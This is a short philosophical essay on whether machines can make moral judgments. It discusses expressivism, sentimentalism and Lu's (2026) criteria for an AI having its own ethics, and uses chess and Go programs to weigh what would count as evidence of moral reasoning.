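For expressivists, whether a machine can make value judgments depends partly on what disapproval is. If disapproval has to be a felt emotion, a machine without feelings can't judge. If it is whatever state leads someone to avoid, prevent and criticise a thing, a machine might have it, and tests of behaviour would be direct evidence. Lazar raises a similar question about sentimentalism, which bases moral judgment on emotion. A morally competent machine that felt nothing might be a counterexample, but if its moral judgments depended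 on circuits that work like emotions, that might support the theory.

Lu (2026) argues in *Meta-ethics and AI* that theories philosophers devised for humans may need rewriting before we can use them to answer questions about machines. Lu proposes that an AI would have its own ethics, and not just its designers', if it could derive its own moral principles, intend to act on them, and revise them when they conflict. None of these abilities requires consciousness, though Lu leaves open whether full moral responsibility does.

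Lu models the argument on the history of game-playing machines. When Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, observers credited fast search and human-written rules. AlphaGo and its successors later beat the best Go players with strategies that nobody had taught them, and professionals began to study their moves. People found it natural to say that these programs understood Go.

Lu denies that current language models reason morally, on the grounds that they produce verdicts by predicting the next word and can't derive the principles they should follow. This fits badly with the rest of the proposal, which defines the abilities by what a system can do, not how it does it. Whether a model can derive and revise principles is an empirical question, and most people would also fail a standard that required them to come up with principles unaided.

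A more serious limit of the comparison with Go is that ethics has no final score to check principles against. Professionals could tell that AlphaGo's strange moves were good because they won games. If a machine proposed a new moral principle and people began to live by it, its popularity wouldn't show that it was right, since people have adopted terrible principles before.
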